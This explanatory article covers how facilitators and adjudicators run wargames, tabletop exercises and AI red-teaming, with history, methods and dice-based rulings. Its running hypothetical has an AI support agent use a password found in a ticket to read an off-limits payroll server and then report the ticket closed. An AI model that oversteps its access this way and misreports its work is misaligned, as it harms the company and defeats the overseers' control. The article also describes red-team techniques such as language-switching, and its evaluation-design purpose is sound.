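# Human facilitators and adjudicators in AI red-teaming and wargame-style evaluations

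## The exercises and the people who run them

Wargames, tabletop exercises and red-team exercises test how well a plan, an organisation or a machine holds up. Participants work through an invented conflict or crisis, or deliberately attack a system. Armies have run such exercises since the 1820s. Emergency planners, companies and network defenders adopted them later, and in recent years AI developers have begun to test their models in a similar way. The exercises need staff who belong to neither side. A facilitator guides the participants and leads the debrief, the structured discussion after play. An adjudicator decides what each action achieved, since actions in an invented war have no real outcomes to observe.

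### Four kinds of exercise

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions against opposition in an invented situation, and the consequences of earlier decisions shape later ones. Organisations word this differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) quotes a NATO definition that covered any rule-based simulation of a military operation, but does not adopt it because it left out the players' decisions. NATO has since included them. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, requires players who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond.

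On that definition, the players have to be human. If an automated system makes the decisions, NATO Allied Command Transformation classes the event as computer-assisted analysis, even if the system runs thousands of simulated campaigns. So a language model that acts alone in a simulated network, with software scoring the run, is not playing a wargame. The event comes much closer to being one if human defenders can respond to the model.

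Without a live enemy, the friction can still come from scarce resources, negotiations, patchy information and injects, which are news or events that the organisers introduce during play. The Ministry of Defence places more emphasis on the opponent and calls adversarial play perhaps the key characteristic of wargaming. It cites William McCarty Little of the US Navy, who in 1912 attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

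A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US emergency-management agency FEMA, calls for an experienced facilitator, who presents a list of problems to the group. In the simplest version, described in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays constant throughout. In a more advanced version, the facilitator introduces problems one at a time, by written message or simulated telephone call, and the participants' decisions affect what happens next in the scenario.

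By then the tabletop is starting to resemble a game, and the boundary between the two is unclear. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists the seminar game, a led discussion with no formal adjudication, as the least rigid type of wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a stricter test from Rex Brynen of McGill University, under which a structured discussion is not a seminar game if actions in it have no effect, nobody plays an adversary and no consequences build up over time. Brynen's test is more useful because an observer can check whether a decision at ten o'clock changes the situation at eleven.

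In a red-team exercise, one group emulates an attacker against a real system or organisation. In the cybersecurity version, described in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, a *blue team* defends an enterprise's information systems, typically over a significant period and in realistic working conditions, under rules that a neutral group helps to set and monitor. Under NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the attackers should also demonstrate what works for the defenders. Because the target is a working system, many outcomes, such as whether a stolen password opens a server, can be observed directly and don't need an umpire to imagine them. How much a break-in matters is still open to judgement.

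An automated model evaluation gives an AI model a fixed set of tasks and uses software to score its answers. Standard practice for these tests is still being worked out. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST asked for public comment on a draft guide to them. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* that NIST has also launched a programme that scores models on test data they have not seen. Hiding the data makes sense because these tests have an answer key, which a model could otherwise learn in advance.

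| Exercise | Do people decide during play? | Does an opponent react? | Do the organisers know the right answer beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Yes | Usually | No |
| Tabletop exercise | Yes, in discussion | Seldom; most injects follow a script | In part: existing plans serve as a yardstick |
| Red-team exercise | Yes, the attackers and often the defenders | Yes, if defenders take part | In part: they know what must not happen, but not how it might |
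| Automated model evaluation | No | No | Yes |

A program can mark an exercise if there is a full answer key. Otherwise, a person has to look at what a participant did and make a ruling (a decision on that one action or output), which becomes part of the result.

Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, do not fit the table well. NAAIMES (2026), guidance hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes both red-team testing and agentic evaluations. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further problems with reliability, the software built around the model, and the set-up of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs. Agents are also hard to mark because they choose their own route, and an answer key may cover only the result and not the steps that led to it.

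### Who does what

The sponsor is the person or body that commissions an exercise and will use its results. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises a design team to stop work if the sponsor has no problem for the game to address. Players make the decisions. The red team plays or emulates the adversary, and the blue team defends or decides. A test of an AI system adds one more participant, the model under test, whose behaviour the exercise should reveal.

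The staff who run the exercise and belong to neither side form the control cell, which many people call the white cell. It may be one person or several hundred. The control cell delivers the injects and keeps the invented world consistent as the players change it. The Ministry of Defence puts a game controller in charge during play, who has the final say on routine decisions. The colours cause confusion because white stands for the referees in cybersecurity but for diplomats, international organisations and humanitarian bodies in the Ministry's scheme. NATO Allied Command Transformation prefers to name each team for what it plays instead of using colours.

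Analysts record what the players decide and why, and work out what those decisions mean for the sponsor's question. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants a lead analyst involved from the beginning, and at least one or two analysts for each team of players, partly because the work is tiring.

Facilitators keep the game on time, explain the rules and see that players give the kind of input the exercise needs. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends placing one with every team that sits in a separate room. Facilitators also spare players from having to master the game system, which the UK Ministry of Defence says lets them concentrate on their decisions. Adjudicators decide what the players' actions did and tell them the result, using fixed rules, rules that can be overridden, or judgement alone. Even when a simulation computes every result, NATO Allied Command Transformation wants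 a designated adjudicator, if only to check that the staff are using the simulation properly.

Suppose a blue team announces that it will close a harbour. The facilitator asks who would give the order, and makes sure the logistics officer who has been shaking her head gets to speak. The adjudicator rules that the order took six hours to reach the port and that two ships left before it arrived.

One person often both facilitates and adjudicates, and small wargames routinely combine the roles. In a matrix game, a player gives several reasons why a proposed action would succeed, and the others argue against it. The UK Ministry of Defence assigns the whole process to a single "facilitator/umpire", who leads the argument and suggests adjustments on the way to an outcome. The referees in NIST's *White Team* have even more duties. They enforce the rules, answer questions, score the teams, resolve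 problems and usually draw the lessons as well.

Having one person both facilitate and adjudicate saves staff, but the two jobs conflict. Players have to feel free to try things, and NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some refuse to make any decisions in a wargame because they fear being judged for a wrong choice. A facilitator tries to reduce that fear, but the reassurance is harder to believe if the same person then announces that the plan has failed.

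### From the Prussian umpire to the AI red team

The umpire in Prussian Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") was both facilitator and adjudicator, and also did most of the control cell's work. Earlier German wargames were based on chess, and players moved their own pieces across squares. Georg von Reisswitz, a junior officer who had taken over the project from his father, put an umpire between the players and the map. In 1824 he showed the game to the Prussian king and to the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, who recommended it to the whole army. The elder Reisswitz had presented an earlier, unfinished version to the king in 1812, the year that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) mistakenly gives for the army's adoption of the game.

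Reisswitz's players wrote orders for their troops and handed them to the umpire. He moved the blocks as he thought real troops would have understood the order, and showed only those units that both sides could see. He could hold back a message between two players on the same side, or let the enemy capture it. He used tables to determine how far troops could go. In a two-minute turn, a cavalry squadron could cover 400 paces over open ground, 250 through light forest and 100 uphill. When units met, he rolled dice and worked out the losses. He decided anything the rules did not cover, so the role called for an experienced and impartial officer.

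Later editions added more rules, and by the 1870s the game had become hard to run. Lieutenant Wilhelm Meckel complained that the rules stopped umpires from using what they knew and could never cover everything that happens in a battle. He also thought that calculating casualties slowed play but hardly affected players' decisions. His most serious complaint was that few officers would bother to learn the rules, when the army was already short of umpires. Meckel kept the dice and loss tables, but in 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping those too and letting the umpire decide every outcome. This "free" Kriegsspiel largely replaced the "rigid" kind among professionals. It was quicker to learn and used the umpire's experience, but a player who doubted a ruling no longer had a table to check it against.

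Other armies copied the Prussian games after Prussia's victory over France in 1870–71, and increasingly used them to study questions that governments had to answer. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France, with himself and his staff as umpires. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. One of the game's architects arranged for the results to be raised in Parliament. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with reshaping British mobilisation plans. However, it overstates the game's consequences by including the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed in 1904.

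During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran military simulations for the US government. In the 1960s, American officials used the Sigma games to test proposed strategies for Vietnam. Businesses and humanitarian organisations now use wargames too. Many matrix and seminar games deal with politics, economics and society, and do not involve war.

The term "red team" has a similar history. Kriegsspiel used blue blocks for the Prussian side and red for the enemy, and in RAND's simulations red stood for the Soviet Union. Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computing to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same work.

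After the attacks of September 2001, the US military came to use "red teaming" in a second sense, to mean criticizing its own side's thinking. An Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers and officials how to challenge assumptions. British doctrine calls the people who play the enemy a red cell and the critics a red team.

AI developers took the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity. Testers usually learn what a model is not supposed to do and then try one prompt after another to make it do that, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. They think the practice has become too narrow because AI companies mostly look for flaws in models they have already built. Red teaming in the critical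 sense would begin by asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no best practices for this kind of testing, and it was unclear what "breaking" a model meant or what counted as a failure. Part of the problem may be that AI developers borrowed red-teaming from cybersecurity, where a red team faces human defenders and a neutral group referees. In AI red-teaming as CSET describes it, every tester is an attacker, the model's own safeguards are the only defence, and there is no referee. The roles are different again in tests where a model plays the adversary.

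### An invented example: the support agent

In a hypothetical exercise, a company tests an AI support agent in a copy of its network while human defenders watch. The agent must close 20 technical support tickets, and the payroll server is off limits. In one run, the agent uses a password left in a ticket to read a payroll record, then reports the ticket closed.

The company now has to establish what happened, whether it counts as a failure, and what to do about it.

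## What a facilitator does during an exercise

In the support-agent exercise, the facilitator works with the defenders who watch the agent and the managers who will use the result. The facilitator mostly asks questions, and it is difficult to do this without steering the answers.

### From the sponsor's question to the end of play

The facilitator starts by asking the sponsor what she will decide after the exercise. Suppose the sponsor is the company's head of IT, and she wants to know whether the agent is safe. An afternoon's exercise can't settle that, but it can help with a narrower decision. If she is deciding whether the agent may handle payroll tickets, the exercise should test what the agent does near payroll data. If she is deciding how many people should monitor the agent, the exercise should test whether the defenders notice a break-in, and how quickly.

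In *Facilitation*, background reading for wargaming courses in Canberra in 2020, OpAnalytics advises organisers to choose a facilitator early enough to take part in this planning. It warns that sponsors may be too close to their own problem to describe it correctly, and that the mistake may surface only at the end, when the sponsor says the team has solved the wrong problem.

The facilitator then learns the scenario, including how its details depend on one another. Players lose respect for a facilitator who doesn't know the facts, and he may have to make up an inject that fits them on the spot. If he announces that the payroll server has gone offline, the agent shouldn't be able to read a payroll record ten minutes later. In LECMgt's *Facilitating Tabletop Exercises*, Roger Mason, who runs such exercises, says he arrives near the venue early on the day and checks whether anything related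 to his topic has happened overnight.

The briefing covers the rules, the timetable and what the players should do. It also asks them to treat an invented situation as if it were real, which trainers in medical simulation call a "fiction contract". The Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook* (2022) says that players should be able to learn from their mistakes without the pressure of assessment. A facilitator can promise that only if the sponsor agrees to it. If managers later use the exercise to rate their staff, those staff will not believe the next facilitator who makes that promise.

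The facilitator opens each turn by briefly stating what has changed, what the players know and what they have to decide. For example, the facilitator might say that it is 10:40, the agent has closed twelve tickets, an alert shows its account logging in to payroll, and the defenders have ten minutes.

After the defenders decide, the facilitator asks them why. Two defenders might both leave the agent running, one because she thought the login was legitimate and the other because he didn't know whom to call. The company can help the first with a clearer alert and the second with a phone number, but it wouldn't know this from a record of their choices alone.

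OpAnalytics suggests several ways to draw out players' reasons. The facilitator can ask a player who objects to repeat what he thinks he heard, since the objection may come from a misunderstanding. The facilitator can ask a player lost in jargon to explain the problem as if on the phone to his mother, and one who struggles with words to draw it. The facilitator also watches for people who seem to want to speak but don't.

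Simple questions can expose gaps in a plan. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 exercises in which American health departments responded to invented outbreaks. Most departments had some plan to open extra treatment sites, but most of these plans failed under even modest questioning. One participant said they had tents and beds but no "pop-up people to staff them".

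Facilitators have to decide when to introduce each inject. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, the facilitators spaced their prompts according to a prepared timeline and the groups' progress on their tasks. Following a fixed timeline shows whether a team can keep up, but a team that falls behind early may never reach the part the sponsor cares about. Waiting for the team to finish each task avoids that problem but removes the time pressure. The Australian Army wants players' decisions to drive the story, so an inject that cancels a decision just to return to the script is a bad one.

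Someone has to keep a record throughout the exercise, and this is usually a scribe because the facilitator is busy. The record should give the time of each decision, what the players knew, why they chose as they did, and every hint from the facilitator. The sponsor needs to know, for example, if the defenders checked the payroll log only after the facilitator asked whether they had looked at all the logs.

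Play ends at a set time or when the players have finished the task. The emergency medicine exercise ended when the residents had sorted and treated all the casualties. Before people leave, the facilitator reads back the main points so that anyone can correct them. OpAnalytics advises against committing to a contentious result in the first quick report, because later review of the material may show it was wrong. The report should also record who still disagrees and why, or the dissenters may conclude that the organisers held the exercise to get an endorsement.

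### How neutral can a facilitator be?

OpAnalytics insists that players must see the facilitator as unbiased, whether or not a suspected bias is real. It therefore advises against letting the study's director facilitate, because players may suspect the director of wanting to buy a particular piece of equipment. Players' cooperation does depend on how they see the facilitator, but a bias that nobody notices is arguably worse for the results, because nobody will correct for it.

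A facilitator who favours no answer can still have a lot of influence, because every question directs participants' attention. Dausey and colleagues varied how much the facilitator intervened according to the purpose of the exercise. In seven of their 31 exercises he only introduced the scenario and gave updates, in 13 he led the discussion and asked questions throughout, and in the other 11 he joined in occasionally. A well-placed question helps people learn in a training exercise, but in an evaluation it can hide that nobody would have thought of the issue without it.

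**Nobody contradicts a senior participant.** For example, the director of security says at once that his team would shut the agent down, and everyone nods. The facilitator could ask the junior analysts to speak first next time, which brings out their views but may force them to disagree with their boss in public. Having everyone write down a decision before anyone speaks gives independent answers, but it takes time and loses some of the discussion. Speaking privately with the director during a break takes almost no effort, but it works only if he agrees to hold back. The facilitator could also do nothing, on the grounds that the director would speak first in a real incident too. The exercise then shows how the team really decides, but the sponsor may never hear that an analyst knew shutting down the agent would lock out the night shift.

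Differences in rank between facilitators are hard to remove, even with a script. *Changing the conversation* presents guidelines for nurses and doctors who jointly lead team training in medical simulation. The guidelines gave each profession its own lines and included questions about hierarchy and power. When the researchers tested the first version, the joint briefing worked well, but doctors still led most of the debrief. The researchers recommended a larger role for the nurses early on and asked the doctors to watch videos of themselves.

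Players sometimes reject the scenario. Defenders might object, for example, that the agent could never have found a password in a ticket because a filter removes passwords. They may be right, or they may be avoiding an uncomfortable test. The facilitator can keep their trust by changing the scenario, but the exercise may then no longer test what the sponsor wanted. If he insists on the scenario and the filter turns out to work, the findings are worthless.

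The facilitator can compromise by writing the objection on a board, known as the parking lot, and coming back to it at the end. This keeps the game moving, but he has to save time for it, and the objectors may play half-heartedly until then. OpAnalytics also lets players with a serious grievance "play under protest" and make their case after the game.

A facilitator can also take players back to an earlier point in the exercise. OpAnalytics describes a filmed seminar on press freedom in which the panel got stuck on whether a journalist could be arrested for holding stolen documents. The facilitator, Professor Benno Schmidt, took them back to an earlier point and dropped the question of theft, and the debate moved on to other issues. The drawback is that players learn they can escape the consequences of what they did. The Australian Army makes a similar complaint about planning games in which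 the blue team keeps going back in time until its plan works.

It is better to find such objections before the exercise. Dausey and colleagues worked with the health departments to make their scenarios credible. For the support agent, that would mean asking an engineer about the filter, and that engineer would then know too much about the scenario to be a player.

A facilitator who helped build the agent may know more about it than the players do. If he answers every technical question, play goes faster, but the defenders start asking him what to do, and the exercise measures his knowledge instead of theirs. If he doesn't answer, a player's false belief may distort the rest of the exercise. He can pass questions to someone else, as the American Academy of Pediatrics suggests when it recommends that an expert on the scenario help the exercise director answer them, but this requires another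 person, who may have biases too.

The organisers could instead choose someone who knows less. Mason thinks a general understanding of the topic is enough. OpAnalytics thinks expertise may be a handicap, since players may assume that a former submarine commander has a submariner's opinions. But a facilitator who keeps asking what common terms mean will annoy the players, and may not notice when one of them claims something impossible.

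A reasonable rule is for the expert to correct players on facts they could look up in a real incident, but not on their judgements. For example, the expert can tell them that the agent's account has access to payroll, but they decide whether that is worth waking the director for.

### What experts agree on, and what nobody has tested

Most advice on facilitation comes from experience. Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues tried to collect it systematically in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and can revise its views after seeing the group's earlier answers. Their panel of 16 researchers and professionals listed 40 features of an exercise in the first round and reached consensus on 29 of them after two more rounds.

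The experts agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief are critical. They also agreed that an exercise can achieve its aims without closely resembling a real crisis or using formal decision-making tools. Anyone with a small budget can therefore spend it on a facilitator before paying for realistic props.

The panel thought good facilitation was critical but disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how active the facilitator should be and how far to hold participants accountable. The hard cases above involve much the same questions.

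A consensus like this shows what experienced people believe. It can help a newcomer avoid common mistakes, and agreement among people from different fields counts for more than one practitioner's opinion. But experts rarely see the same exercise run twice with different facilitators, so they can't easily tell whether an exercise went well because of the facilitator or the players. They may also share the same mistaken habits. Some of them, like Mason, a co-author of the study, facilitate for a living and have reason to think facilitation matters. Wallace and colleagues say that good design is difficult to test experimentally.

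There seems to be little or no experimental evidence on facilitators in this field. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise, and none was an experiment that varied the facilitator. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers still recommend selecting and training facilitators carefully, and call for more rigorous research. They excluded exercises held only for teaching, or only inside hospitals to improve care there, so they could have missed such an experiment in those settings.

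Facilitators behaved differently across the 31 exercises of Dausey and colleagues, but any effect of the facilitator can't be separated from the effects of scenario and region, because eight of the 13 exercises with a very active facilitator were smallpox exercises in western states. A proper test would give similar teams the same scenario and randomly assign each team a facilitator who only delivers injects or one who also asks questions. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the comparison could then count the problems each team found.

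### Exercises about AI

Participants in exercises about AI may not know how AI systems fail, so the facilitator has to provide more information. On 13 June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that it took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 experts from companies and government agencies spent four hours working through how they would share information and respond together to an invented attack involving an AI-enabled system.

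Some of the companies were new to this kind of cooperation. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that part of the task was to establish a shared vocabulary and connect the newcomers with companies that already worked with the agency. Even "AI incident" could mean either an attack on an AI system or an attack on some other system that an AI had created. If participants don't agree on the meaning at the start, they can spend an hour agreeing on a response without realizing that they have different events in mind.

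CISA's announcement consists largely of praise from officials and participating companies, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the exercise worked. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise that followed from it, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the agency's playbook for AI incidents. By April 2026 the US Army was holding its own second AI tabletop, with 14 industry executives at the Pentagon. The Army wanted to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to its article *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

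Facilitators did more teaching at a workshop at TrustCon 2025, a conference for people who work on online safety. In *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, Weedon, Skeadas and Amos (2025) call it both a tabletop exercise and a red-teaming workshop. It was closer to a red-team exercise, since participants attacked working chatbots. They played users of a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor called "Ask the Historian".

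The facilitators taught participants threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong, and gave them example prompts and instructions for getting unexpected answers from a model. The participants then made up their own situations. One falsely told the history tutor chatbot that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the chatbot kept repeating it. Others switched from English to Spanish, and models that had kept to appropriate limits in English gave them unrequested advice on infidelity.

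This help can also skew the results, because people who have just learned a few techniques tend to find the failures those techniques are good at finding. Weedon and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed, so their examples show that these failures can happen but not how often. A facilitator could let participants try the chatbot before showing them any prompts, and record separately what they find before and after.

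Participants could know how to provoke a chatbot and still not know what counted as a failure. One participant, playing someone with depression, asked the therapist chatbot for the tallest buildings in New York City. The chatbot gave an accurate list, and the people in the room had to decide whether that was a failure.

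## How adjudicators decide what happened

The workshop participants could at least read what the chatbot had answered. Suppose instead that the company plays the support-agent exercise on paper before it builds a copy of its network. The player who speaks for the agent announces that, at 10:40, it logs in to payroll with the password from the ticket. The blue team consists of managers, the defenders who would see an alert are at their desks in another building, and there is no log to check. Somebody has to rule on whether the defenders would notice the login within an hour, which the organisers could observe if the copy of the network were running.

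### Fixed rules, judgement or both

Like Kriegsspiel, adjudication can be rigid, with fixed rules deciding the outcome, or free, with the umpire deciding by judgement alone. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide for staff at the US Naval War College, Burns compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts from rules but may override them.

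A rigid adjudicator would look up the payroll login in a table the organisers wrote beforehand. In the table, defenders take 40 minutes to notice a login to a restricted server during working hours, so they notice this one at 11:20.

A semi-rigid adjudicator looks up the same 40 minutes. But she remembers that last turn the blue team told its staff to ignore alerts from the agent's account because there were so many. She overrides the table and rules that nobody notices.

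A free adjudicator rules from experience, without a table. For example, an adjudicator who used to run a security desk might think that staff would see a payroll login at the end of the month as routine. He would then rule that they find out the next morning, when the finance department asks about the login.

Rigid rules can involve chance. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a 25 per cent chance of hitting. A deterministic rule gives 25 hits every time, while a stochastic rule uses a random number, so the number of hits can vary.

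OPAnalytics' *Adjudication* gives an example in which a shot has a 12 per cent chance of destroying a target, a 9 per cent chance of immobilising it, a 14 per cent chance of disabling its weapons and a 65 per cent chance of leaving it able to carry on. The adjudicator draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.12 destroys the target, one between 0.12 and 0.21 immobilises it, and one between 0.21 and 0.35 disables its weapons. The number drawn is 0.183, so the target can't move. Because the result depends on a random draw, nobody can predict it and the adjudicator has no say in it.

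### Open and closed rulings

Adjudicators also have to choose whether to rule in front of the players. In closed adjudication, the control cell decides alone and then tells the players. In open adjudication, both sides are present, and Burns likens the process to a facilitated discussion in which the players themselves determine the result.

Turnitsa treats open adjudication as a fourth method alongside rigid, semi-rigid and free. It is clearer to treat openness and rigidity as separate choices, because a group can decide outcomes together either by applying a table or by arguing without one. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Army's concept developers run games that combine semi-rigid rules with open adjudication.

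Closed rulings let adjudicators keep secrets. If the defenders miss the payroll login, the blue team should not hear about it. With an open ruling, the managers would learn of a break-in that their own staff had not seen, and they would have to plan their next move while pretending not to know.

At the Naval War College, adjudicators give each side only the information it would have in a real war. The drawback is that players can't see why they got a bad result. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication there, says players are usually unhappy with their results and conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. The adjudicators, who can see both sides' orders, often think the same of the players, although both groups consist of subject matter experts.

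Open rulings let players correct an adjudicator who has misunderstood their order. But these rulings take up everyone's time, and the players have a stake in the outcome.

### The matrix game, step by step

Chris Engle created the matrix game in the United States and published it in 1992. According to the wargaming group Wargame Developments, he wanted a player to be able to act as a whole country, including its culture and beliefs. Players in his game argue in words. Earlier designs gave these factors numbers and combined them in formulas, which Engle found complicated and irrelevant.

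Engle's players stated an action, a result and up to three reasons. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, adds reasons against. Tom Mouat, a British Army major who has run matrix games since 1988, has each player begin by naming a single action with a measurable effect. In the paper exercise, the agent's player might say that the agent reads a payroll record and no defender notices within an hour. She gives three reasons:

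- The password is valid, so the login causes no error.
- The agent's account logs in to servers all day, so one more login looks normal.
- The defenders change shifts at eleven.

The other players then look for reasons the action would fail. They point out that the payroll server sends an alert the first time any account logs in, and that the auditors recently told the defenders to check payroll alerts first. If they had found no good objection, the action would have succeeded without a dice roll.

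Next, the facilitator weighs the reasons. Mouat warns that players often repeat a reason in different words to gain points. He lets a facilitator count one compelling reason as two, or several weak ones as one. Here the facilitator decides that the first two reasons make the same point, that the login looks normal, and counts them as one. That leaves two reasons on each side.

The player rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of seven or more. Each good reason adds one to the total and each good objection subtracts one, so here they cancel out. Of the 36 possible combinations, 21 add up to seven or more, which gives the agent a 58 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If the facilitator had accepted all three reasons, a six would have been enough and the chance would have been 26 in 36, or 72 per cent. The facilitator's judgement that two of the reasons were the same therefore lowered the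 chance by 14 percentage points.

The player's slight advantage is deliberate, because Mouat wants actions to succeed and the story to move on. A successful action's result stands until another action changes it, and players can later cite it as a reason. The blue team can't argue on its next turn that the login never happened, but it can change who watches the alerts. If the roll fails, the explanation comes from the objections already raised, in this case that the defenders saw the first-login alert.

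A player can't use an argument to make another player agree to something. If the agent's player wants the head of IT to extend the agent's access, and someone is playing the head of IT, she has to ask that player. Mouat recommends at least six turns of no more than half an hour each, so that players have time to act, react and deal with the consequences.

### Estimating the odds as a group

Mouat used weighted dice for years but came to think they made too little use of what the group knew. For analytical games, he now recommends that everyone present estimate the odds. After the arguments, each person chooses a probability without discussing it, and they all reveal their estimates at once. The facilitator combines the estimates, briefly discusses any extreme ones, and rolls percentage dice.

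Mouat prefers to combine the estimates using the mode (the most common answer) or the median (the middle one), because both are quicker to find than the mean. A small group's answers may have no mode, so the median is the practical choice there.

Participants can use printed cards to estimate how likely an event is. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* has cards for 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent, each with a phrase such as "almost certain". Numbers are safer than phrases; for example, the deck labels 50 per cent "probable", which many people would take to mean more than an even chance. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat (2025) recommends asking anyone who calls an event "definite" or "impossible" to give a percentage. He adds that English has no adjective that most people understand as a 30 per cent chance.

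In the paper exercise, five adjudicators estimate the chance that the defenders notice the payroll login within an hour. They write their estimates on slips of paper because the deck has no cards for 40 or 60.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimates | 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 per cent |
| Median | 50 per cent |
| Mean | (30 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 90) ÷ 5 = 54 per cent |
| Range | 60 percentage points |
| Roll needed for the defenders to notice | 50 or less |
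| Roll | 52 |
| Ruling | The defenders do not notice within the hour |

One adjudicator wrote 90, which pulls the mean up. If that adjudicator had written 70 instead, the mean would have dropped to 50 and the median would have stayed the same. One person with an extreme view, or a wish to influence the game, therefore affects the median less than the mean.

If the group had used the mean, a roll of 52 would have meant that the defenders noticed. The two methods give different rulings on only four rolls in a hundred, 51 to 54, but the group should still choose one before rolling the dice.

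An analyst learns more from the five estimates than from the roll. The median and the ruling would have been the same if all five adjudicators had written 50, but they disagreed, so the analyst asks the adjudicators who wrote 30 and 90 for their reasons.

Perhaps the person who wrote 90 knows that the payroll server also sends a text message to an engineer on call. Somebody can check that, and then the group can estimate again. Or perhaps they all know the same facts but disagree about how carefully tired people read alerts. More discussion is unlikely to settle that, but the company could stage a login in the copied network and time the response.

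Either way, the sponsor should hear that the experts' estimates ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. If she reads only that the defenders missed the login, she may think the exercise tested their attention, when the result came from a roll of the dice.

OPAnalytics suggests going back to a contentious ruling and playing on from the opposite outcome to see what would have happened. It warns that players can't forget the first version, that someone whose boldness led to trouble may become cautious, and that analysts can mix up the two versions. Using two separate groups would avoid most of these problems but cost twice as much.

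Even when adjudicators write their estimates on secret slips, a confident speaker in the debate they have just heard may have moved them all in the same direction. *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), from Britain's defence research laboratory Dstl, warns that estimate cards can reinforce groupthink. Jones (2025) writes in *Expressing Uncertainty* that the probabilities players assign depend partly on how well they hide their own doubts and notice other people's. Analysts can easily check for a speaker's influence by collecting estimates before and after the arguments. If everyone moves towards the best speaker without learning a new fact, they should trust the first set more.

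Competitive players may also choose whatever number helps their side. Mouat suggests it may be necessary to stop players from voting on their own actions.

### When to roll dice

Dice are useful when everyone accepts that an outcome is uncertain and the game needs one result to continue. They can produce bad luck that no adjudicator would dare to impose on a senior officer. They also make a player face the risk in her own plan. Mouat hands her the dice and asks if she is content with the odds. If she isn't, she can spend the turn on preparation instead, which delays her response to her opponent.

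Some people refuse to roll because they associate dice with children's games. Mouat tells them they can avoid the dice by proposing something everyone agrees can't fail. He says special forces soldiers and senior commanders have no problem with dice, and advises choosing them to roll first. If a senior guest still refuses, the group can vote on whether the action succeeds, with "not sure" as a third option. A narrow result with few unsure votes suggests the action would be divisive in the real world too.

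Rolling dice does harm if it ends an argument that the group needs to have. If the players dispute whether a password filter works, a hurried facilitator might call the odds fifty-fifty and roll, even though an engineer could quickly find out. The result would then look like a fact about the network, though the group still wouldn't know whether the filter works.

The same can happen with disagreements about causes. One expert might think the defenders would miss the login because they get too many alerts, while another thinks they would catch it because payroll alerts appear in red. The company can act on either explanation. If the facilitator averages their estimates and rolls before they explain their reasoning, the record will contain only a number. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the American research organisation CNA, argues that experts who debate an outcome can identify and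 weigh the possibilities much better than dice alone. Debating first and then rolling keeps the benefits of both methods.

Dice can also keep a game from answering the sponsor's question. If she wants to know how the managers respond to a break-in, a roll of 52 would mean they never learn of one, so the control cell should rule that the defenders notice it. Mouat similarly writes in his slides that the effects of chance can be a distraction when leaders' decisions matter most.

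### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed during play | Consistency | Can players see the reasons? | Use where no data exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fast with simple tables or a computer | High | Yes, if they can read the rules | Weak: the designer guesses in advance |
| Semi-rigid | Slower, as the staff must use the rules and also judge | High until someone overrides a rule | Only if the adjudicator explains each override | Fair |
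| Free, closed | Fast for one umpire, slow for a panel | Low | Seldom | Good for a plausible result |
| Matrix game with weighted dice | Slow: every action needs a debate | Low | Yes, though the weighting may be unclear | Good |
| Group estimates | Slow: a debate and then a round of estimates | Depends on who is in the group | Yes, including the disagreement | Good, if the spread goes in the record |

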